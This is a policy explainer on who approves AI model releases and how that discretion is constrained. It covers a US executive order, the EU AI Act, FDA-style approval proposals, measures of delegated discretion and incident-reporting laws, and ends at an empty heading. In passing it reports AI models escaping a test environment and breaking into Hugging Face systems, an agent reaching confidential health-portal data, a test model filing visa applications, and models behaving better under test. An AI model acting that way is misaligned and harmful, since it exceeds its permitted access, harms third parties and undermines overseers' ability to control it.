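# Limits on the discretion of regulators and AI companies over safety approvals

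## Who decides that an AI model is safe enough to release?

A safety sign-off is the decision that a company may train an AI model further, use it internally, or release it to customers. Someone makes this decision for every model, whether or not a law mentions it. That may be a company executive, a board of directors or a government official. The decision-maker's *discretion* is the range of decisions they can make without breaking a rule or being overruled. A *constraint* is a rule or a body that narrows this range or discourages some choices within it.

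Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, though each law defines the category differently. Officials have approved drugs, aircraft and factory emissions for decades, and political scientists have long studied how legislatures control those officials. AI regulation has a much shorter record, so people who design rules for AI take much of their evidence from the older fields.

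### Who holds the authority in December 2026

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, the developer decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and no official has to approve it first. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish safety frameworks that set out which risks they test for and which safeguards they require before going ahead. Their own staff apply these rules. Governments have partial powers related to the decision, which vary widely in strength.

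The US federal government's part in this decision rests mainly on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the central role to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency. Under section 3(a), several departments build a classified set of tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. Only cyber capability counts, so on a plain reading, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside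 the category.

Under Section 3(b), a developer that chooses to take part can ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners". It can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to design the scheme.

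Section 3(c) of the order prevents anyone from reading that section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But it does not bind Congress, and section 5(a) preserves every agency's existing legal authority. In June, the administration acted outside the voluntary scheme when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot use the order to sue, and neither can a hospital that suffers an attack from a model the government never examined.

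The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that under a voluntary scheme, a major developer may decline to join, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find anything. A developer also has some reason to stay out, since taking part may expose it to probing questions about its architecture, training data and adversarial test results.

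A small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, handles civilian testing. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because the administration prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI". The centre does not license models. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service noted that they left out other frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

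The centre also has more ordinary weaknesses. According to the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it has no permanent leader and a budget of 10 million dollars a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials anonymously told the news agency that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform. It still publishes on methods. On 24 November it asked for public comment on a draft guide, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra help that a model gives someone attempting a task. But the public seems to have lost access to findings about named models, which outsiders would need to question a safety approval.

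On 29 September Trump and executives of six AI companies signed a one-page accord in which the companies promised to adopt internal controls, outside audits and third-party evaluations. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), called this a light approach and noted that Trump himself described it as "self-policing". The Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has 120 days to send Trump a report on AI risks and standards for advanced models (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). It can recommend rules, but Congress has given it no power to hold a model back. In October the task force declared that companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models, but its statement included no penalty or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration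 mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

California and New York can require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and can seek fines from those that don't (New York from 1 January 2027). But neither state approves models before release. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release when developers give it access, but it has no legal power to demand access or stop a launch.

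The European Commission has more legal power over models than any of these bodies. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But the Commission does not approve models before release. The provider decides for itself whether to put a model on the market, presumably with the risk of a recall in mind, and any intervention by the Commission comes later.

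### Why the decider gets discretion, and how it goes wrong

Most of these arrangements involve what economists and political scientists would call a principal-agent problem, in which a principal, such as a legislature or a board, hands a decision over to an agent. Principals delegate because agents know more. A legislator cannot run tests on a model, and a board member will not read ten thousand pages of test transcripts. But the same knowledge gap makes the agent's decisions hard to check. An agent who wants a launch for private reasons (a bonus, a rival's release date, the hope of a future job) can present that preference as a technical judgement, and the principal does not know enough to tell the difference. The principal could instead write a rigid rule, such as "no release if the model scores above 60 on this test". That would prevent the abuse, but it would also stop the agent from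 acting on a discovery that the test is a bad one.

The information gap between regulators and developers is wide in AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes how a regulator could end up deciding with incomplete information. It may see only some of a known laboratory's tests, judge the original model but never see a modified version, see every test when the tests themselves miss the dangerous behaviour, or not know that the laboratory exists. An episode from October 2026 gives some idea of how much officials depend on what developers tell them. Anthropic informed the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications through the department's public web form in August, and one more in May. The department had processed none of them and found no damage to its systems, but Anthropic told it weeks or months after the applications were submitted.

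The principal-agent framework fits relationships inside a company, where the board delegates the launch decision to executives. It fits the relationship between the US government and developers more loosely, because Congress never gave developers the power to approve frontier models, and they have it only because nobody else has taken it.

A sign-off can go wrong in two directions. A *false approval* is the release of a model that turns out to be unsafe. A *false hold* is the delaying or blocking of a model that was safe enough. A little arithmetic helps to see how private ends enter the choice between them. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence available, that the model is unsafe. Let *A* be the cost of a false approval and *H* the cost of a false hold. Releasing has an expected cost of *pA* and holding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*H*, so someone who wants to keep the expected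 cost low releases the model when

*p* < *H* / (*A* + *H*).

Suppose, for illustration, that releasing an unsafe model does society 99 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. A model should then be released only if the chance that it is unsafe is below 1 percent. A company that would bear a tenth of the harm from an unsafe release but the whole loss from a needless delay faces a ratio of 9.9 to 1, so its threshold rises to about 9 percent. The company would release models whose risk is between 1 and 9 percent, while the public would want them held, even if both read the evidence the same way and nobody lied. An official who is blamed for disasters but not for delays has the opposite bias and will hold back models that should be released.

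The formula also separates two kinds of reform that people often confuse. The first is to make the decider stricter or more lenient, which moves the threshold and reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The second is to get better evidence about *p*, which is the only way to reduce both kinds of error.

Legislatures and boards have four formal devices for limiting the person who decides whether to release a model. A duty to report limits what the decider can hide. A review panel gives a group other than the decider the job of examining the safety evidence, and it limits the decider more if its finding is binding rather than advisory. A review deadline limits how long a release can be put on hold. The reviewer must decide by a set date or lose the chance to object, and a default rule determines whether the model is then released or stays on hold. A sunset clause limits how long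 the power to decide lasts, because the law expires on a set date unless someone renews it.

Reports and panels are mostly meant to improve the evidence behind the decision. A deadline with release as the default is meant to reduce false holds, where a safe model is kept from release, but it may well increase false approvals, where an unsafe model is released. Outside the formal rules, fear of reputational damage and bargaining between governments and developers also influence the decision.

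### Approving a model the way regulators approve a drug

These devices limit a power that somebody already holds. A more ambitious proposal would move that power from the developer to a regulator. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged Congress to create a regime for AI like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may be sold in the United States, and others proposed licences for developing models, deploying them or running large data centres. Carpenter and Ezell took up the idea in a paper a year later. Carpenter had written a history of the FDA and some of the mathematical models of how such agencies behave, so the paper is more exact than most about what FDA-style regulation would involve.

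Under approval regulation, a regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking the next step, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take it. A rule must do both to fit the definition. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, had developers report certain test results to the government but gave no official a veto based on them. Many other rules, in AI and elsewhere, restrict entry to a market without tying it to experiments that the regulator has required.

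The two powers reinforce each other. The regulator can dictate how firms run the tests because it won't grant approval without acceptable results. Firms test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator probably sets a higher standard than they would set for themselves. Drug companies also earn more from their newest products than from older ones, so even a profitable company has reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will soon judge its next application. That last incentive should carry over well to AI, where new models quickly replace old ones. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the expense lies in the experiments, not in the agency's decision. A faster agency would therefore not be enough to make approval cheap.

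They ask whether the conditions that make approval workable for drugs also exist for AI, and they find several missing or in doubt. They take no position on whether approval is the best way to regulate drugs.

| What approval needs | Drugs | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A stable product | A molecule stays the same molecule | Fine-tuning and added software can change a model's risks after approval |
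| Firms the regulator can identify | Sponsors are known and have departments that deal with the agency | The main developers are known; the firms that adapt and deploy their models are harder to follow |
| Harms it can measure | Known side effects, such as liver damage, with estimated probabilities | Harms whose probability nobody can state, and some that nobody has imagined |
| Tests it can observe | Trials are on record, and outside statisticians routinely advise on them | Developers hesitate to share information, and may not document internal tests |
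| Development it can observe | A new drug is hard to sell in secret | Very large training runs leave traces at data centres; smaller or foreign ones may escape notice |

The analogy with drugs also fails before release. A drug that fails its trials harms nobody if it is never sold, but an unreleased model can still do harm if someone steals or copies it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval would have to come before a large training run.

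They identify two obstacles as the greatest, one of which is enforcing both rigorous testing and limits on development and release. Even the FDA struggles with enforcement. Companies had made 85 commitments to follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26. Supervisors do watch banks closely, but government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. CAISSI's $10 million would not pay for one percent of those examiners.

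The other obstacle, which they think may be more important, is that AI tests do not produce the kind of evidence that approval depends on. A drug trial counts known harms in a large sample. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, is closer to a bank stress test, which covers only the scenarios that somebody thought of. The stress tests that supervisors ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better under test than in use. If the tests reveal little, a regulator with a veto is stricter than the developer but no better informed, and the public gets fewer false approvals only by accepting more false holds.

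*Certified Safe* (2024) argues for an approval system based mainly on that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Developers would need authorisation before starting any training run above a high computation threshold. During training, the regulator would set requirements for the model, and the developer would plan experiments to test whether it met them. The developer could release the model only after it passed. The paper argues that this is feasible because few firms can afford such training runs, development follows standard stages at which a regulator can require approval, and requiring approval gets companies to disclose information they would otherwise keep to themselves.

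The proposal relies on aviation's safety record of two deaths in American commercial flying since 2010. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the count excludes the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019 aboard the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. A collision over Washington killed 67 more people in January 2025. A more serious problem is that the proposal's own list of unsolved challenges includes writing requirements that would guarantee a model is ready and devising reliable experiments to show that a model meets each one. Carpenter and Ezell raise much the same objection.

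They leave open the possibility of an approval regime for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to reach its present form. The US law of 1906 only let the government act against drugs already on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, helped by advances in pharmacology and statistics and by particular crises. They suggest that regulators could similarly learn what AI approval would need from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports. They acknowledge that gradual learning assumes one can recover from mistakes, which might not be possible with the worst AI harms. Whether regulators can wait for the tests to mature therefore depends on whether one expects a catastrophic false approval within a few years.

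Since 2024 the United States has done little of this learning. Biden's reporting rule covered no existing model when *Certified Safe* appeared, and Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. His own order of June 2026 is voluntary. The science of testing has advanced, but not enough to meet the objection. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale AI ran about 30 models on it and found that they usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. This result is useful, but nobody can yet turn such a test score into a probability that releasing the model leads to an attack. The federal guide to measuring uplift is still a draft.

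Both parts of approval regulation, review before release and the power to restrict a model, exist in December 2026, but nobody has combined them. The NSA and CAISSI can examine a model before release if the developer agrees, but they cannot block its release. The Commission can restrict a model, but developers don't have to wait for its decision before releasing one.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, is likely to press for enforceable NIST standards and independent audits before release. Her party disagrees over whether to go further, with licences or a federal charter like a bank's. Trump keeps his veto until January 2029, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so comprehensive legislation may not pass unless there is a major AI incident.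 The 1938 law that first required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug also followed a disaster. In 1937, more than 100 people died from a liquid medicine that contained a poison used in antifreeze. Its maker had checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity.

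## How can the freedom left to a decision-maker be measured?

Watching officials at work is a poor way to measure their freedom. If Congress never cuts an agency's budget, rejects its nominees or rewrites its powers, Congress may have lost interest, or the agency may fear Congress too much to defy it. The political scientists Barry Weingast and Mark Moran pointed out this ambiguity in 1983. One way around it is to read the laws that gave officials their powers and count the provisions. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) did this for the major American laws of the post-war decades in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, and used the same method in their book *Delegating Powers*, published that year.

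### The discretion index

Their index combines two numbers. The delegation ratio, *r*, is the share of a law's major provisions that hand a decision to the executive. A provision counts if it gives another governmental body the authority to move policy away from the status quo. The examples that Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *Coding Rules for Discretion*, give include setting the criteria for a decision, issuing waivers or subpoenas, choosing who receives a grant, and creating a new agency. The constraint ratio, *c*, is the share of 14 types of constraint that appear at least once in the law. Discretion is then

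*d* = *r*(1 − *c*).

The article's formula is an equivalent subtraction, with the constraint term already multiplied by *r*. A law would score 1 if every provision delegated authority and nothing constrained it, and 0 if it delegated none, however many procedures it contained.

Suppose a law has 50 provisions, 20 of which delegate authority, and contains 4 of the 14 types of constraint. Its discretion is 0.4 × (1 − 4/14), or 0.29. If the legislature adds a reporting duty, a time limit and a duty to consult, the law has 7 of the 14 types and its discretion falls to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Each new type of constraint lowers this law's discretion by about 0.03, whichever type it is.

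Counting provisions requires judgement, so two researchers coded each law independently, a third checked their work and the authors checked it again. They worked from the summaries in *Congressional Quarterly*, a publication that covers Congress, rather than the laws themselves.

### When Congress delegates less

The sample was 257 important laws passed between 1947 and 1992. On average, 28 percent of a law's provisions delegated authority, a law contained between four and five of the 14 types of constraint, and its discretion score was 0.18. Twenty-five laws delegated no authority, and only nine scored above 0.5. Congress delegated at a fairly constant rate throughout the period but added more constraints over time, so average discretion fell.

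Congress delegated far more authority on some subjects than on others. It kept tax policy almost entirely to itself, and only three of the 136 major provisions in the Tax Reform Act of 1969 delegated substantive authority. It delegated much more on defence, health and pollution. Epstein and O'Halloran attribute the difference to legislators' interest in re-election. A legislator can win support with a tax break, but airline regulation has "only a political downside", because voters notice crashes and don't reward anyone for their absence. AI safety looks more like airline safety than like tax in this respect, which would make Congress fairly willing to delegate it.

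They then used regressions to test three explanations of how much Congress delegates. When one party held the presidency and the other controlled at least one chamber of Congress, laws left about 0.04 less discretion. That is more than a fifth of the average, or between one and two extra constraints in the invented law above. Congress gave the executive more discretion when the views of the committee handling a bill were far from those of the rest of its party, presumably because other members trusted the committee less. It also delegated more on complex subjects. The three effects were roughly equal in size.

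The evidence for complexity is the weakest of the three. Epstein and O'Halloran measured complexity mainly by how many hearings a committee held, but committees hold hearings for publicity as well as for information. The sample also contains only laws that passed, so it omits cases where Congress distrusts a president too much to pass any law. On frontier AI, that may be the most common outcome.

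Later research mostly supports the general picture. *Delegation and Lobbying*, a 2025 review, reports, citing work by several other teams, that legislatures delegate less under partisan conflict and more when agencies have expertise that legislators lack. It adds that pressure from interest groups can make delegation more attractive. For AI, the first two findings point in opposite directions. Congress's lack of technical knowledge favours delegation, but from January 2027 a Democratic Congress would be delegating to agencies under President Trump, and that partisan conflict would discourage it. If Congress does pass a law on safety approvals, the older evidence suggests the law would have many procedures attached.

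### Coding the American order and the European Act

The 14 types of constraint can also serve as a checklist for the two texts that give governments most of their role in safety approvals. The table's second column gives the share of the 257 American laws that contained each constraint. The third column applies the checklist to the Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409, and the fourth applies it to the EU AI Act's rules, as adopted in 2024, on general-purpose models and their enforcement.

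| Constraint | US laws | Executive Order 14409 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on appointments | 32% | No | Doubtful: experts on the scientific panel must be independent |
| Time limit on the power | 50% | Doubtful: up to 30 days' access to a model | Doubtful: power to amend some rules lasts five years but renews itself |
| Spending cap | 50% | No | No |
| Legislature must approve | 12% | No | No |
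| Another executive body must approve | 11% | Doubtful: three departments act jointly | Doubtful: a committee of member states votes on some measures |
| Legislative veto | 13% | No | Yes: Parliament or Council can block certain amendments |
| Reporting duty | 55% | No | Yes |
| Duty to consult | 29% | Yes | Yes |
| Public hearings | 12% | No | No |
| Appeals | 26% | No | Yes |
| Prescribed procedure | 79% | Doubtful: a classified testing process | Yes: companies have a right to be heard |
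| Outside review of the agency | 7% | No | No |
| Exemptions | 46% | No | Doubtful: some open-source models escape some duties, but with no end date |
| Compensation or extra time | 16% | No | Yes: models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 |

The order has one clear constraint, the NSA director's duty to consult before deciding which models qualify, and three doubtful ones. The 30-day limit, for example, is doubtful because Epstein and O'Halloran ask whether delegated authority expires after a fixed period, and here only the government's access to a particular model expires, not its authority to run the scheme. The order also requires no reports on how officials use these powers, although more than half of the American laws in the sample had such a requirement.

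The delegation ratio for the order is just as uncertain. The order has ten paragraphs, excluding the statement of purpose and the general provisions. Four clearly delegate, covering new cybersecurity directives and programmes, a clearinghouse for software flaws, the threshold for covered models, and the voluntary scheme. Two others clearly do not delegate. The remaining four tell officials to prioritise or expand existing work, and a coder could count these as delegation or not. With four delegating paragraphs and four constraints, discretion is 0.29. With eight delegating paragraphs and one constraint, it is 0.74, and only four of the 257 laws scored higher.

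The AI Act has six clear constraints and four doubtful ones. Whatever the Act's delegation ratio, counting only the clear constraints reduces measured discretion by 43 percent, and counting all ten reduces it by 71 percent. The ratio depends heavily on which parts of the Act the coder includes. The chapter on general-purpose models mostly imposes duties on companies, while many of the Commission's powers are in a later chapter on enforcement, so counting only the chapter on general-purpose models would make the Commission look weaker than it is.

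On these codings, the Commission faces many more procedural constraints than the NSA director, which is probably right. But the high discretion score for American officials is misleading, because the order's most important limit fits none of the 14 types. That limit is section 3(c), which bars reading the scheme as authority for mandatory licensing. The NSA director is largely free to decide which models count as covered, but that decision cannot delay a release if the developer objects.

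Epstein and O'Halloran count only powers given to governmental bodies, so their index measures the freedom of the officials around the decision but not that of the company executive who makes it. Someone could adapt the index to a company by treating the board as the legislature and the safety framework as the statute, though the 14 types would need rewriting.

### What a count of provisions leaves out

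The score can misrepresent how much freedom officials have. If Congress replaced the invented law's reporting duty with a rule that it must approve every decision, the score would stay at 0.20, because each counts as one type of constraint out of 14. A constraint also counts only once however often it appears, and it lowers the score for the whole law even if it applies to one minor grant of power. And if Congress added 50 provisions that delegate nothing to the law's original 50, the delegation ratio and the score would both halve, although the officials' powers would be unchanged.

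Weighting the constraints equally is defensible because choosing other weights requires knowing how much each constraint changes an official's behaviour, which is usually what the researcher is trying to find out. For a single safety decision, though, it makes more sense to report the list of constraints than the score.

A constraint written into a law may also have no force. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that the legislative veto was unconstitutional, but a coder who follows the list still gives a law a point for containing one. Coding can miss power that officials exercise outside the text, too. Coding the voluntary scheme, for example, would not have captured the administration's demand in June 2026 that Anthropic suspend access to a model.

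Officials' freedom also depends on whether the people above them agree with one another. Epstein and O'Halloran discuss this as bureaucratic drift, in which an agency moves policy away from what lawmakers intended and the lawmakers can't agree to move it back. Suppose the House would accept a 1 percent chance that a released model is unsafe, the Senate 2 percent and the president 5 percent, and they pass a law intended to produce 2 percent. An official who would accept 8 percent can allow 5 without being overruled, because reversing the decision takes a new law and the president would veto it (assuming Congress lacks the votes to override him). If all three wanted a figure between 1 and 2 percent, the same official under the same law could go no higher than 2, even though the index would be the same in both cases.

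Another approach is to ask experts on how the government works, as *Where Is Presidential Power* does to measure presidential discretion. Experts can account for informal pressure, which a count of provisions cannot. But their answers are limited by what they know, and much of the American scheme for testing models is classified.

### Counting words instead

John Huber and Charles Shipan proposed statute length as a simpler measure in their book *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002). If two legislatures write laws on the same subject, the longer law probably settles more of the details and leaves fewer to officials. They compared American state laws on medical care for the poor and, separately, labour laws across parliamentary democracies.

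Length has two advantages over the index. Any two people who count the words will get the same number, whereas they might calculate different delegation ratios for Executive Order 14409. Length also reflects detail about the policy itself, while the 14 types of constraint cover mainly procedure. For example, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold narrows the Commission's choice considerably, but it is not one of the 14 constraints.

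A law can also be long because it grants many powers. Bolton and Thrower criticise page counts for this reason, since they focus on constraint and may miss how much the law delegates. They also criticise the index because it covers a small subset of legislation and overlooks important parts of those laws. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models is several times as long as the order's section on frontier models, and both length and the constraint list suggest that the Commission has less discretion. But the two texts are not directly comparable, because the order is a president's instruction to his own officials and the Act is legislation.

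In *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws*, Franchino (2023) finds hardly any consensus on how best to measure constraints and little debate about the concepts behind the measures.

### Having machines read the laws

Hand coding is slow, which is one reason the original sample stopped at 257 laws. Newer work automates it. In *Measuring discretion and delegation in legislative texts*, Vannoni, Ash and Morelli (2021) analysed the laws of American states with software that breaks each sentence into its grammatical parts. They then identified which provisions have legal force, who the agent is and what action the law delegates. *Understanding Delegation Through Machine Learning* describes a model that estimated authority and constraint in all EU directives and regulations from 1958 to 2017 and accurately reproduced the measures of an earlier hand-coded study.

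High accuracy can mean little when a constraint is rare. If one provision in a thousand contains a time limit, a program that never finds any will be right 99.9 percent of the time. A better test is what share of the time limits the program finds, and what share of the provisions it flags actually contain one.

Large language models can now do some of the reading. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to search Greek laws for vague terms, powers deferred to the executive, circular references and contradictory clauses. Its findings on vague terms and delegation overlapped by more than 70 percent with those of a simpler pattern-matching method. The language model also found more problems overall, mostly circular references and contradictions, which are hard to reduce to a pattern. These results are encouraging, but the two methods can agree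 and both be wrong. Section 3(c) of the American order would be a fair test of either method, because it contains the word "authorize" but its purpose is to withhold a power.

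## What does a duty to report change?

A duty to report looks like one of the mildest constraints that Epstein and O'Halloran counted, because whoever must report still makes the decision. How much the duty matters depends on who reads the report and what that reader can do.

### How a report can restrain the decider

A reporting duty creates a record that would otherwise not exist or would stay inside the company. An outsider, perhaps an official, a journalist or a customer, then reads it. If the record shows a bad decision, that reader can bring consequences for the decider, such as a fine, a lawsuit, a lost contract or an awkward hearing. If any of these steps fails, the decider can carry on as before.

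Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies a similar test, taken from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Outsiders must be able to observe what the decision-maker did, and a competent body must be able to demand a justification and impose consequences. Rost judges that the FDA's system for medical devices that use machine learning meets all three conditions. The agency examines devices before sale, publishes summaries of its decisions, keeps a database of adverse events and can recall a device.

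A duty to report could change which models a company releases by making it expect to bear more of the harm they cause. In the earlier example, society should release a model only if the chance that it is unsafe is below 1 percent, but a company that bears a tenth of the harm would accept a chance of up to about 9 percent. Suppose a public record makes it easier to trace harm back to the company, which now expects to bear a fifth of it. Its threshold falls to about 5 percent, so it holds back models with a risk between 5 and 9 percent, even though nobody has gained a veto. If the company expects nobody to read the record, its threshold stays at about 9 percent.

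Governments can look for bad decisions themselves or wait for someone to complain. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz drew this distinction in a 1984 article on how Congress watches federal agencies. In what they called "police patrols", legislators sample an agency's work through hearings, studies and inspections. With "fire alarms", legislators give citizens and interest groups the means to examine decisions and complain about them, and step in when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms, because patrols use up time on decisions that nobody minds and still miss many violations, while legislators who answer a complaint earn some gratitude.

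The distinction carries over to governments watching AI companies, but the case for fire alarms is weaker there. A farmer who is wrongly refused a subsidy knows about it, but a member of the public can't tell that a company skipped a test before releasing a model, and may find out only when the model does damage. If the damage is catastrophic, a complaint then comes too late to correct the decision. People inside the company are the most likely to notice the skipped test earlier.

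### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has become the model for other American states. It follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group that the governor convened. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

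These large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company applies, and how it reviews both when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a chemical attack. SB 53 does not set the thresholds, but the company must comply with the framework it publishes. Executives can still change a rule that gets in the way of a launch, but if the change is material, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

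A large developer that releases a model must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The summary isn't due until the moment of release, so outsiders may get no time to read it before the model is out.

A company does not have to produce a release report for a model it uses only internally. Instead, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public does not see these summaries. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded that late amendments removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements.

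Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), tampering with them, and loss of control of a model count only if somebody is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

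A break-in in July 2026 shows how narrow the reporting duty is. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*, OpenAI said that its models had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broken into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that develops AI tools. Unless the break-in led to an injury or catastrophic harm, only the deception category could apply, and lawyers could argue about whether the models deceived OpenAI and what the test was designed to provoke. One of the year's most serious AI incidents may therefore not have been reportable under SB 53.

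New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definition of an incident and most of California's duties. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the two states' required frameworks identical, though only New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

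New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when the company concludes that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe one has. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, has to approve any departure from the three-monthly schedule for internal-use summaries, and recovers its costs from large developers. California's office has none of these powers under SB 53.

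The New York legislature first passed a stronger version of the Act. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the original allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, and the final text cut both by 90%. According to a National Law Review summary of a version since replaced, reportable incidents included the escape of model weights, the critical failure of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model. That wording would more plausibly have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

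In the European Union, the duty to report comes from the AI Act, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers companies a voluntary way to meet it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators presume companies following the Code comply with the Act. Companies that don't follow it have to prove compliance by other means.

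A company that signs the Code must send a model report to the AI Office, part of the Commission, before it puts a model on the market. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the report describes the model, the company's assessment of systemic risks and what it did to reduce them. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, but it receives the evidence before release, which the Californian public does not.

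The Code's deadlines for incidents are also shorter. According to the law firm BCLP, they are two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. ALLAI adds that for infrastructure, reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough to require a report. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would fit the cybersecurity category fairly easily. Other cases are less clear, and the law firm Latham & Watkins complained that the Code does not settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

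The US Congress has so far asked AI companies for incident reports without requiring them. According to a press release carried by Targeted News Service, senior House Democrats wrote to five leading AI companies on 29 October 2026 to request reports of misalignment and safety incidents within 48 hours. A model is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developer did not intend. The table compares this request with the incident duties in California, New York and the EU.

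| Source of the duty or request | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Theft of weights or loss of control causing death or injury; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority | $1 million per violation |
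| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours after the company determines or reasonably believes that an incident has happened; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office in the Department of Financial Services; in 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including infrastructure disruption and cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 days for cybersecurity breaches | AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |
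| House Democrats' request | Misalignment and safety incidents | 48 hours after detection | Congress | None |

The House Democrats' request asks for reports in many more circumstances than the state laws do, but it has no legal force. The party had already tried this approach twice. In August its members sent OpenAI 23 questions to answer by 24 August, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. But only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could bring about testimony under oath, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. In September three Democrats asked five companies for a complete list of their models' attempts to get into outside systems. According to Cumhuriyet's Turkish news report *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti*, they cited a June incident in which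 an OpenAI agent reached confidential data on an Australian government health portal and timely notice was not given.

Democrats will gain control of committees and subpoena power in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. They will then be able to compel a company to hand over records or send a witness. A standing duty to report every incident within 48 hours would still take a new law.

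### What government reviewers report

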